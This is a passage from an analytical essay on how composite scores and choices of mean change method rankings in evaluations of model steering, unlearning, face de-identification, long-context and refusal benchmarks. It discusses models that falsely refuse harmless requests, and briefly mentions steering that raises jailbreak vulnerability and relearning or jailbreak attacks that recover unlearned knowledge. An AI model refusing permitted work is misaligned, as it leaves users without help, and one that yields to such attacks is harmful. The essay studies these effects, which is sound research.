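Yang and colleagues also ranked the methods on each side effect and compared the rankings. Agreement was mixed on Gemma-2-2B and generally stronger on Gemma-2-9B. They suggest that the larger model solves harder problems that draw on several shared abilities, so disrupting those abilities lowers many scores together. The smaller model may already do so badly on some tests that further damage doesn't show.

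False refusal was the main exception. Methods' rankings on it correlated weakly or negatively with their rankings on most other side effects, so methods that did less damage elsewhere were often no better, and sometimes worse, at answering harmless requests. One possible reason is that a model with badly damaged language rarely produces a recognisable refusal.

Averaging the eleven side effects can hide a large rise in false refusals. If a method made a chatbot refuse an additional 22% of harmless requests, the composite would rise by only 0.02, and small improvements on the other ten side effects could cancel that increase. Readers concerned about false refusals need to look at that score directly.

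Strongly correlated measurements cause the opposite problem, because they count one ability several times. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between two of the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the average counts nearly the same thing twice. Removing one of the two would reduce the shared ability's influence on the average without requiring agreement on weights.

### Auto Steer and exam questions

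An earlier study, *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), found that a commercial steering tool heavily damaged models' knowledge. The tool, Auto Steer from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a typed instruction such as "be funny", finds sparse-autoencoder features associated with it, and sets their values.

Sprejer and colleagues gave two Llama models 171 exam questions from MMLU, three from each of its 57 subjects, and asked for written reasoning before the answer. They tried 14 behaviours, including humour, formality and empathy, under four conditions: no steering, an instruction in the prompt, Auto Steer, and the instruction combined with Auto Steer. GPT-4o-mini rated the behaviour and coherence of each response from 1 to 5.

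| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama-8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama-8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama-8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama-70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama-70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama-70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
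| Llama-70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

On Llama-8B, the combination Pareto-dominates Auto Steer because it is better on all three measurements. There is therefore no reason to use Auto Steer alone at this setting, however the measurements are weighted. On Llama-70B, Auto Steer has the strongest behaviour, so it stays on the Pareto front.

Sprejer and colleagues judge that prompting has the best overall balance. It also ranks first on both models in a weighted arithmetic mean of behaviour and coherence, as long as behaviour gets less than about 70% of the weight. Including the share of correct answers would only help prompting, which scores highest on that measure too. A composite would do little harm here, although it would hide that Auto Steer lowers Llama-8B's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points.

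Even the separate averages hide large differences between behaviours. Unsteered responses to exam questions already scored about 4.9 for professionalism, so steering could raise that score very little, whereas humour started at 1.0. Steering Llama-8B to be educational cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. When the model was instructed to be concise, its accuracy was still 60.8%. A developer who wants only concise answers would lose much less accuracy than the average suggests.

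Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at the vendor's recommended strength. Their result is fair for customers who use that default, but it doesn't rule out a better tradeoff at another strength. A weaker setting, for example, might have preserved more accuracy. SteerScope tests the methods it covers at a range of strengths to find such tradeoffs.

### Side effects missing from the list

A composite score can't account for a side effect that nobody measured, however it is weighted. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tested methods that steer models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The methods achieved this without reducing general abilities or refusals of plainly harmful requests, so they passed the usual checks, but they also made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. An evaluation without jailbreaks would have found a benefit with almost no downside.

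Some effects also have no agreed good or bad direction. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of effects on safety-related behaviour, found that steering against hallucination shifted models' political views, with results ranging from 21% to the right to 19% to the left. SteerScope's eleven measurements don't include political views. Adding them would mean deciding whether any movement counts as damage or only movement away from a preferred position. Yang and colleagues faced a similar decision with social bias and used its absolute size, so bias against either group counts equally.

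Measuring the target effect too loosely can also hide damage. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against stereotypes worked as intended on pretrained models, but on fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The aggregate metrics hid this difference.

Adding criteria can overturn a favourable verdict even when nobody averages them. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to move steered activations back towards patterns that occur naturally. With sparse-autoencoder steering on Llama-8B, this improved the whole tradeoff between concept and fluency. If the correction also damaged factual knowledge, the corrected version would no longer dominate the original. Adding a separate criterion can remove dominance but can never create it, so a claim that one method dominates another holds only for the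 criteria compared.

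## OpenUnlearning: the last method comes first when privacy is left out

Leaving one criterion out of a composite score can change which method ranks first. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on forgetting, privacy and utility. GradDiff ranked last when the composite score included privacy and first when it didn't, although its component scores were the same in both cases.

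### The task and the three scores

The comparison uses TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 invented the authors, so a language model can't know anything about them until researchers fine-tune it on the answers. The researchers then try to make it unlearn some of the authors (20, or 400 questions, in one common setting). The retrained reference model is a fresh copy of the base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Dorna and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta.

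| Score | Measurements | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Four measures of how well the model can still produce the deleted answers, each subtracted from 1 | The original model, before unlearning, gets 0 |
| Privacy | Four membership inference attacks | A model gets 1 if the attacks work on it exactly as they do on the retrained model |
| Utility | Nine measures of the knowledge it should keep, plus fluency on questions about the deleted authors | The original model gets 1 |

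Dorna and colleagues call the first score "memorization", although a higher value means the model remembers less. Its four measures are the share of an answer's tokens the model predicts correctly, how little of the answer it must be given to complete the rest, the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the answer, and how much more probability it gives to that paraphrase than to a similar wrong answer.

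A membership inference attack uses the probability a model assigns to a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. If the model gives a deleted answer an unusually high probability, it was probably trained on that answer. An attacker who sees an unusually low probability might guess that someone tried to remove the answer. The privacy score therefore drops whether unlearning removes too little or too much.

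The composite is a harmonic mean of three scores, each of which is also a harmonic mean. The utility score has an extra layer, since it combines fluency with the harmonic mean of nine knowledge measures. Apart from the rescaling, this nesting is equivalent to one weighted harmonic mean of all 18 measurements. Fluency has a weight of 1/6, each forgetting or privacy measure 1/12, and each knowledge measure 1/54. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three-part structure but puts all ten utility measures into a single harmonic mean, which cuts fluency's weight to 1/30. Few readers of either paper's results would guess that fluency counts five times as much in OpenUnlearning as in *Spectral Unlearning*.

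### The two rankings

The last column below and the retrained model's score without privacy are new calculations. The other figures come from Dorna and colleagues.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy | Arithmetic mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
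| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| *Retrained model* | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

With privacy included, SimNPO leads and GradDiff is last. Without it, GradDiff leads and SimNPO drops to sixth.

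GradDiff trains the model to make the deleted answers less likely and the retained answers more likely. It forgets far more than any other method and keeps most of the model's utility, but the attacks easily distinguish the result from the retrained model. An equally weighted harmonic mean of three numbers can't exceed three times the smallest, so GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 keeps its composite below 0.01 whatever its other two scores are. In the arithmetic mean, even the worst possible privacy score lowers a method's composite by only a third of a point, and GradDiff comes second.

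The bottom half of the three-part ranking is a poor guide to which method is better. AltPO and IdkNLL both score 0.15, but AltPO forgets about twice as much as the retrained model, while IdkNLL forgets hardly anything. A developer would need to weaken AltPO and strengthen IdkNLL. GradDiff's last place is also less decisive than it looks, because a privacy score of 0.06, which is still terrible, would raise its composite to 0.16, level with the methods just above it.

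Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings. That matches the harmonic mean of all three of its scores, but without privacy the remaining two scores are 0.31 and 0.99, and their harmonic mean is 0.47. With this correction, six of the eight methods score higher than the retrained model they are meant to imitate when privacy is left out, and none does when it is included.

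### Forgetting has a target value

The two-part score is flawed because more forgetting always raises it. Unlearning on TOFU aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the deleted answers, and such a model scores 0.31 on forgetting. GradDiff scores 0.97, far above that target, and the excess raises its two-part score.

The retrained model scores so low on forgetting because it can predict much of an answer it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues tested retrained models on TOFU, the models correctly predicted about 61% of the tokens in the deleted answers, given the tokens before them, because much of an answer consists of common words or repeats the question. An unlearning method could only bring this figure close to zero by making the model worse at ordinary English whenever one of the deleted authors came up.

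The measure that compares right and wrong answers has a similar problem. Suppose an unlearned model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and a similar wrong answer 0.1. Dorna and colleagues' version scores its forgetting at 0.99 out of 1 because the wrong answer is much more likely. But a model that was never trained on facts about the author would probably give the two answers similar probabilities. Choi and colleagues' version peaks when the two answers are equally likely, and it gives the unlearned model only 0.01.

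Multiple-choice tests show most clearly why the lowest possible score can be the wrong goal. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, has four options per question, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right. A model would have to know the answers to get every question wrong.

One remedy is to cap the forgetting score at the retrained model's value, so that a method gets no credit for forgetting more than that model does. The cap leaves SimNPO's three-part score at 0.52 but lowers RMU's from 0.52 to 0.44. Their near tie in the published ranking therefore depends on giving RMU credit for its extra forgetting.

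A stricter remedy is to score each method by its distance from the target of 0.31, in either direction. SimNPO is then the best of the eight methods on forgetting, and it already has the highest privacy and utility scores. It Pareto-dominates the other seven, so any composite that rewards improvement on each of the three criteria would rank it first. The published rankings disagree because they treat forgetting beyond the target differently, and choosing different weights wouldn't have settled how to treat it.

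A company removing instructions for making a toxin may want a model to forget more than a retrained one would, as a safety margin, and may not care whether anyone can detect the removal. Another reason to want extra forgetting is that forgetting measures can miss knowledge a model still has. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a model forget which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." A margin on the same measure might not have helped, though, because the probability had already fallen sharply when the model gave that reply.

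Overshooting also has a downside. Li and colleagues tested their own methods on MUSE-Books, where a model must forget the Harry Potter books. These methods suppress a model's likely rephrasings along with the original answer. In this table, lower scores on the first two measures mean more forgetting.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of the books | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.471 | 0.691 |
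| Retrained | 0.145 | 0.303 | 0.687 |
| SimNPO | 0.220 | 0.301 | 0.601 |
| BS-S (Li and colleagues' best method) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.385 |

SimNPO almost exactly matches the retrained model on knowledge of the books, and it is closer to that model than BS-S is on the other two measures. BS-S went well past the target and lost nearly half of the original model's utility. Li and colleagues describe the zeros as complete forgetting and SimNPO's forgetting as far from complete, but SimNPO is the better choice for someone who wants a model like one that never saw the books.

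### Tuning on one score and ranking on another

Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, with different learning rates and other settings, and kept the version with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of this step because measuring it requires extra data of the same kind that the model has never seen, as well as the retrained model, and a developer who had the retrained model would not need to unlearn anything.

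This reason is sensible, but the three-part ranking therefore compares versions chosen by their two-part scores. Suppose one GradDiff setting had scored 0.40 on forgetting, 0.60 on privacy and 0.85 on utility. Its three-part score of 0.56 would have put it in first place. But its two-part score would have been 0.54, so the tuning procedure would have discarded it in favour of the version with a two-part score of 0.87. GradDiff's last place reflects how its most aggressive successful version did on privacy, and a gentler version might have done much better.

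Other results suggest that gentler versions of GradDiff exist. Li and colleagues also tuned it on the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, with the same small Llama model, and their version forgot less than the retrained model (0.49 to 0.58 on their scale). The learning rate may explain the difference. Li and colleagues kept it at 0.00001, while Dorna and colleagues tried values up to five times as high. Choi and colleagues found that forgetting with this kind of method increases with the learning rate until the model starts to break down.

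Li and colleagues tune and rank methods by the same score, which removes the mismatch. But a method with more settings to try then tends to get a more inflated score. Their search grids contain 25 combinations for each of their own two methods, 12 for NPO and 7 for GradDiff. The effect may be small, but BS-S leads NPO by only 0.01 to 0.07 on TOFU. Giving each method the same number of trials, as *OpenUnlearning* does, would have made the comparison more convincing.

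### Whether to count privacy

Later papers that build on *OpenUnlearning* differ in how they treat privacy. Li and colleagues adopt its forgetting and utility scores but leave privacy out of the composite, and they give no reason where they define it. Choi and colleagues keep all three scores because forgetting, privacy and utility often conflict, and they don't want strength in one to hide a method's weakness in another.

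*OpenUnlearning* gives a good reason to leave privacy out. Dorna and colleagues tested how well 12 metrics detect knowledge that a model has or lacks. The membership inference attacks were good at telling models trained on the deleted answers from models that weren't. The researchers then took unlearned models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and compressed them to 4-bit precision. This shouldn't restore any knowledge, but the attacks' results often changed. On a scale where 1 means stable, the attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.61, while the measure of how easily a model completes a deleted answer scored 0.95. One of the composite's three parts is therefore based on some of the least stable metrics in the study.

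Leaving privacy out did little visible harm in Li and colleagues' own TOFU results. None of their methods exceeded the retrained model's forgetting score by more than 0.01, and the retrained model had the highest composite score in all nine combinations of model size and amount to forget. A two-part score can rank methods sensibly as long as none of them overshoots the retrained model's forgetting score. But it doesn't show when a method overshoots, and tuning on it encourages overshooting.

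Whether to include privacy in the comparison should depend on why someone wants the data removed. If a person asks a company to delete their records, privacy should be included, because it matters whether an attacker can tell that the model was trained on them. Privacy matters much less when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge that anyone can find in a textbook.

Including privacy in a composite score doesn't guarantee that it will affect the ranking, because its scale matters too. Choi and colleagues score privacy as 1 minus the difference between an attack's AUC on the unlearned model and its AUC on the retrained one. An AUC of 0.5 is random guessing, and 1 is a perfect attack. The retrained models' AUCs averaged between about 0.4 and 0.5, so no model can differ from them by much more than 0.6, and the lowest possible privacy score is around 0.4. The original model gets 0.38 for privacy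 on this scale, compared with 0.10 in *OpenUnlearning*.

A privacy score of 0.38 would be enough to change the result for GradDiff. With its other scores unchanged, its harmonic mean would be 0.61, while SimNPO's couldn't exceed 0.59 even with perfect privacy. GradDiff would therefore beat SimNPO under a composite that gives privacy a third of the weight.

The milder scale also lets extra forgetting make up for weaker privacy. On a larger Llama model, one of Choi and colleagues' methods, SU-RMU-SOAP, matches the retrained model's composite of 0.74, and they call the two indistinguishable under their metrics. But the method scores 0.72 for forgetting and 0.85 for privacy, while the retrained model scores 0.64 and 1.00. If the method received no credit for forgetting beyond 0.64, its composite would be 0.71, which is still strong but lower than the retrained model's.

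Dorna and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own rankings, warning that different ranking schemes can produce very different orders. They add that the field has no standard for which metrics to use in tuning and which to save for the final comparison. They don't propose an ideal scheme, but they released all the unlearned models from the study so that other researchers can develop fairer comparisons.

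## Open-MMUnlearning: one results table under several rules

A composite score can place a model that has lost most of its abilities close to one that works normally. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text, and scored each method by the arithmetic mean of forget quality, model utility and robustness.

Two methods, GD and MIP-Editor, tied for first place at 0.647. The model before any unlearning scored 0.622, higher than three of the ten methods. The retrained reference model scored 0.638, and three methods beat it. Chen and colleagues say the ranking depends on the aggregation rule, and they published the three component scores, so anyone can check how much.

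### What the three scores contain

The comparison uses MLLMU-Bench, a set of pictures of people with questions about facts such as their job or birthplace. The unlearning methods try to remove 10% of this material from a model and keep the rest.

| Score | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Forget quality | Five equally weighted parts: wrong answers about the deleted people, a comparison of true and false answers, a low probability for the original answer, and two measures of similarity to the retrained model |
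| Utility | Half from questions about people the model should remember, half from seven general benchmarks |
| Robustness | One third from attempts to recover the knowledge by changing or probing the model, one third from altered questions and images, one third from membership inference attacks |

GD is called GradDiff in OpenUnlearning, and GA is the same method without the training on retained answers. MIP-Editor edits only the paths of neurons that contribute most to the deleted answers. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions, but with the correct answer made less likely. MMUnlearner limits the forgetting updates to parameters that matter more for the deleted knowledge than for the rest. SMFA trains a small add-on to refuse questions about the deleted people, then removes the changes that conflict most with retained knowledge.

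### Ten methods, rescored

The three component scores and the arithmetic mean come from Chen and colleagues. The last three columns are new calculations from their rounded figures.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Robustness | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Utility as a share of the untouched model's | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.589 | 95% | yes |
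| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.612 | 107% | yes |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.609 | 108% | yes |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.632 | 0.592 | 102% | no |
| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.585 | 98% | yes |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 | 0.569 | 91% | no |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 | 0.593 | 104% | no |
| KL | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.617 | 0.566 | 93% | no |
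| GA | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.171 | 16% | yes |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 | 0.318 | 35% | yes |
| *Untouched model* | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 | 100% | |
| *Retrained model* | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 | 105% | |

The harmonic mean breaks the tie, with MIP-Editor still first, UNDIAL a close second and GD down to fifth. At GD's scores, one point of utility raises the harmonic mean as much as about 3.8 points of forget quality, whereas the two count equally in the arithmetic mean.

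That rate of 3.8 partly reflects how hard the utility tests are. Even the untouched model scores only 0.421 on them, and it gets just 2.6% right on VizWiz, one of the general benchmarks. Dividing utility by the untouched model's score, as OpenUnlearning does, raises GD's utility to 0.95 and its harmonic mean to 0.822. That puts GD second, between MIP-Editor (0.828) and UNDIAL (0.821), so its fall to fifth depends on the scale of the utility score as well as the choice of mean.

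Requiring a minimum utility gives another set of winners. Among methods that keep at least 95% of the untouched model's utility, GD has the best forget quality. At 97% the winner is MMUnlearner, and at 100% it is UNDIAL. GD's win is uncertain because the 95% minimum is 0.39995 and GD's utility is rounded to 0.400. If its exact utility were below the minimum, MMUnlearner would win at 95% too.

MIP-Editor is first or joint first under both means but wins at none of these thresholds. Its lead over UNDIAL comes entirely from robustness, because UNDIAL scores slightly better on both forget quality and utility.

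Pareto dominance removes four methods. MIP-Editor is better than RMU, MANU and KL on all three scores, and GD is better than NPO on all three. The six that remain include GA and SMFA, even though both lose most of the model's utility. GA remains because it has the highest robustness, and SMFA because its robustness is 0.005 higher than MIP-Editor's. Without the robustness score, only GD, MMUnlearner and UNDIAL would remain, the same three methods that win at the thresholds.

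KL, GA and SMFA rank below the untouched model on the arithmetic mean. They also rank below it on the score that Chen and colleagues used for tuning, which is the average of forget quality and utility. The untouched model gets 0.554 on that score, while the best versions of KL, SMFA and GA get 0.543, 0.430 and 0.420. GA might have done better with a wider search, since Chen and colleagues tried only three settings for it and 27 for methods such as NPO. As in OpenUnlearning, a different tuning score might also have selected different versions.

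### Why a broken model looks robust

GA's training objective has no term that protects other knowledge. The resulting model scored 0% on six of the seven general benchmarks and 36% on the seventh. In four pairs of examples shown by Chen and colleagues, the model left out the correct answer in all four cases where it should have forgotten it and in all four where it should have remembered it. Its text was often repetitive.

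Such a model does very well on most of the robustness tests. If it can no longer name anyone's birthplace, a jailbreak meant to get a deleted person's birthplace fails, and the failure counts as resistance. GA gets a perfect score on four of the five tests with altered questions and images. It also gets 0.997 on relearning, in which an attacker briefly trains the model on related data to bring the knowledge back. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GA's robustness may partly reflect a general inability to answer.

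In the arithmetic mean, this apparent robustness partly offsets the damage that produced it. Compared with the untouched model, GA loses 0.355 of utility but gains 0.122 of robustness and 0.087 of forget quality. The gains make up for 59% of the loss, so the mean falls by only about 0.05.

After SMFA, the model still answers questions about the people it should remember almost as well as the untouched model does, but it scores 0% on six of the seven general benchmarks and 6% on the seventh, possibly because training it to refuse some questions also made it refuse unrelated ones. Its robustness is only 0.019 higher than the untouched model's.

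GD has a milder version of GA's problem. It lowers accuracy on classification questions about the deleted people from the untouched model's 38.8% to 4.1%, and this raises its forget quality. But it also lowers accuracy on one set of people the model should remember, from 36.7% to 0.9%. The model seems to have lost much of its ability to answer this type of question about anyone, and part of that loss counts as successful forgetting in the composite.

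A better robustness score would measure how much an attack changes the model's answers. GD's score after relearning is 0.772, close to the untouched model's 0.759. Before relearning, GD's forgetting score on the same kind of tasks was about 0.90, so it fell much further than the retrained model's, which went from 0.77 to 0.76. Relearning seems to have undone most of GD's extra forgetting, and a score taken only after the attack doesn't show this.

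### Forget quality barely separates the reference models

No aggregation rule can fix a measurement that fails to detect forgetting. Forget quality is 0.687 for the untouched model, which has forgotten nothing, and 0.696 for the retrained model, which never saw the deleted material. This difference of 0.009 is much smaller than the differences between many of the methods.

In the OpenUnlearning comparison, measuring each method's distance from the retrained model corrected for excessive forgetting. Here the same measure would absurdly count doing nothing as nearly ideal unlearning, because the untouched model is closer to the retrained model's score of 0.696 than every method except KL.

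The problem starts with the untouched model, which fills in the blank correctly for only 13.5% of the questions about deleted people, compared with 12.5% for the retrained model. On a second set of classification questions, the retrained model is more accurate, at 40.4% to 27.4%. The probability of the original answer does separate the two models (0.499 to 0.254), but it makes up only a fifth of forget quality.

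Chen and colleagues also tested the metrics. They trained some models with the target facts and some without, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer probability scored 0.924, fill-in-the-blank accuracy 0.626 and classification accuracy 0.604. BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases, had the best combined result once they included stability under compression and relearning, but it isn't part of forget quality. Replacing the two weak metrics with BLEU might improve the ranking more than switching from one mean to another.

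### When does the choice of mean matter?

The rankings of the ten methods by arithmetic mean and by harmonic mean have a Spearman correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. On other benchmarks, this correlation varies from much lower to much higher.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 language models work with long texts. It ranks models by the harmonic mean of three category scores: basic operations such as retrieval, applications such as answering questions about code, and broader tests of reasoning over long documents. Ranking by the arithmetic mean instead gave correlations with the original ranking of 0.995 for texts of up to 128,000 tokens and 0.997 for texts of up to a million. No model moved more than three places. Even ranking each model by its worst category gave correlations of 0.945 and 0.988.

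The choice of mean changes almost all the results in a study of face de-identification, which alters pictures of faces so that recognition software can't identify the person. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored 12 methods on privacy, image quality and how well they preserved three kinds of information: visible traits such as age and expression, subtle cues such as gaze, and the tiny changes in skin colour that reveal a pulse.

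Adv-Makeup, a method that adds artificial make-up around the eyes, scores between 0.52 and 0.96 on everything except privacy, where it scores 0.012. It ranks first of the 12 methods by arithmetic mean and last by harmonic mean. Across all 12, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.03, so a method's place in one is almost no help in predicting its place in the other.

The difference between the means follows from a short calculation. Take two scores with an average of A, one of them d above it and the other d below it. Their harmonic mean is

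H = A − d²/A.

The harmonic mean is thus the arithmetic mean minus a penalty for imbalance. With more than two scores, the variance approximately replaces d². Two methods rank in opposite orders under the two means only if the method with the higher arithmetic mean also has the larger penalty, and the difference in penalties exceeds its lead.

Options rarely swap places when the criteria rise together, because a strong option then scores well on most of them and averages well above a weak one. In ATLAS, the models' ranks on basic operations and on applications correlate at 0.74 for the shorter range of texts and 0.88 for the longer one. Overall scores for the shorter range run from 33 to 78, so the penalty can differ a lot between models before many of them swap places.

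When criteria trade off, strengths and weaknesses cancel in the average, so very different options can have similar averages but very different penalties under the harmonic mean. In the face study, privacy and the preservation of visible traits have a rank correlation of −0.87. In Open-MMUnlearning, utility correlates at about −0.3 with forget quality and −0.5 with robustness. GD and MIP-Editor have the same average, but GD's scores are less balanced, so its harmonic mean is 0.058 below its average, compared with 0.035 for MIP-Editor.

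### Comparisons that survive any weights

Economists had a similar problem with the weights in indices of national development. *Rank robustness of composite indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) proposes a measure of how robust a comparison between two countries is to changes in the weights. It finds that some rankings hold under any weights and others are fragile.

With a weighted sum, option X scores at least as high as option Y under every set of weights only if X is at least as good on every criterion. This is Pareto dominance, apart from exact ties. In *Composite Indices* (2013), the same three economists linked the share of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau. For two criteria without ties, tau is the share of pairs that both criteria put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. These shares sum to 1, so the share of fully robust comparisons is (1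 + tau)/2. It is 100% when the criteria agree completely, 50% when tau is zero, and 0% when they are exactly opposed.

Foster and colleagues studied weighted sums, but a dominant option also ranks ahead under the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, because raising any score raises all three.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) is close to the ideal case. It tests seven AI models on running a simulated online clothes shop. Business results count for 70% of the score, reliability for 20% and continuous attendance for 10%. Every model got full marks for attendance, so only the first two criteria affect the order. They agree on 20 of the 21 pairs of models, which gives a tau of 0.90 and makes 95% of the comparisons robust. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads on both criteria, so it would win under any weights that count at least one of them. The criteria disagree only on Gemini 3.8 Flash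 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which swap places when the weight on reliability rises from 20% to 40%.

In Open-MMUnlearning, one method dominates the other in only four of the 45 pairs of methods. If the three criteria were unrelated, we would expect about 11. In each of the other 41 pairs, some weights favour one method and other weights favour the other.

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, test whether comparisons hold within an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each criterion. On the arithmetic mean, MIP-Editor beats UNDIAL whenever robustness gets at least 20% of the weight, however the rest is divided. Many people could accept that minimum even if they disagreed about the other weights. GD and MIP-Editor tie at equal weights, so a range that extends to both sides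 of equal weights can't settle which is better.

Changing the mean hardly affects the overall order in ATLAS, but that order can still be wrong for a particular user. For the shorter range of texts, GPT-5.2 ranks third on basic operations but 12th on applications, while Kimi-K2.6 ranks 18th and sixth. A company that needs only one of these abilities should look at that category's score. The overall order also depends on the range of text lengths, and GPT-5.2 falls from fourth to eighth when the texts run to a million tokens.

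### Removing the failures first

Wei and colleagues argue that the harmonic mean is the only sound choice for face de-identification, because a method that doesn't hide identity shouldn't earn a high score by preserving everything else. They are right to reject the arithmetic mean, which ranks Adv-Makeup first although it hid nobody's identity in their test. But the geometric mean, like the harmonic mean, ranks TIP-IM first and the two methods with almost no privacy last. They object that it scores those two methods too close to better ones, but this doesn't matter to someone who only needs the order.

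Setting a minimum privacy score excludes the failing methods more directly. Wei and colleagues measured how often each method stopped recognition software from matching a face to the original, with the software set to wrongly match one in a thousand pairs of different people. Three methods succeeded for 93% to 96% of faces, and the other nine for at most 27%. Among those three, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all rank TIP-IM first, TI-DIM second and CIAGAN third. Across all 12 methods, the harmonic mean ranks Chameleon third, although it is one of the nine that leave most faces recognisable.

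In Open-MMUnlearning, the ranking still depends on the choice of mean after the two failed methods, GA and SMFA, are removed. The correlation between the arithmetic and harmonic rankings falls from 0.79 to 0.60, because both means had placed those methods at the bottom. The eight remaining methods still trade forgetting against utility, and their arithmetic means are all within 0.03 of one another. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into gaps this small, since they chose each method's best version on the same test questions they used for the final scores.

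## Refusal interventions: harmful answers against false refusals

Researchers report harmful answers as a percentage of harmful prompts and false refusals as a percentage of harmless prompts, often using similar numbers of each. An average of the two percentages hides how many requests each kind of error affects. Real users probably send far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so one percentage point of false refusals may affect a thousand times as many requests as one point of harmful answers.

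### How researchers count the errors

XSTest, an early benchmark for false refusals, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts contain an alarming word, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", which is a question about closing a program. OR-Bench later added harmless prompts on ten kinds of sensitive topic. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, and reports the average of the two false refusal rates.

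*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models for false refusals. The models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts. A false refusal rate therefore means little unless the test is named.

The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Under the criteria in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), an answer that looks helpful but withholds the core information is a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale instead, from a direct answer to a refusal that scolds the user or ends the conversation. A response that declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative gets a 2, only one step from a direct answer.

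Partial answers can count in opposite ways within one paper. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) treats a partial refusal of a harmless prompt as an error on XSTest, but a safe partial answer as a success on FalseReject. A cautious model that behaves the same way on both tests could therefore do badly on XSTest and well on FalseReject.

### From two rates to one number

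*Refuse without Refusal* reports results on harmful and harmless prompts separately. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* merges the two XSTest errors:

wrong rate = (250/450) × false refusal rate + (200/450) × harmful answer rate

The weights match the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so the result is the share of all 450 prompts that the model handles wrongly. How much each type of error counts therefore depends on how many safe and unsafe prompts XSTest happens to contain.

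Another option is F1, a standard score for classifiers. If a refusal counts as flagging a request as harmful, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of refusals that were justified and the share of harmful requests that the model refused.

Suppose an intervention cuts harmful answers from 10% to 2% of harmful requests and raises false refusals from 2% to 8% of harmless ones. Whether the composite score improves depends on the formula used.

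| Score | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
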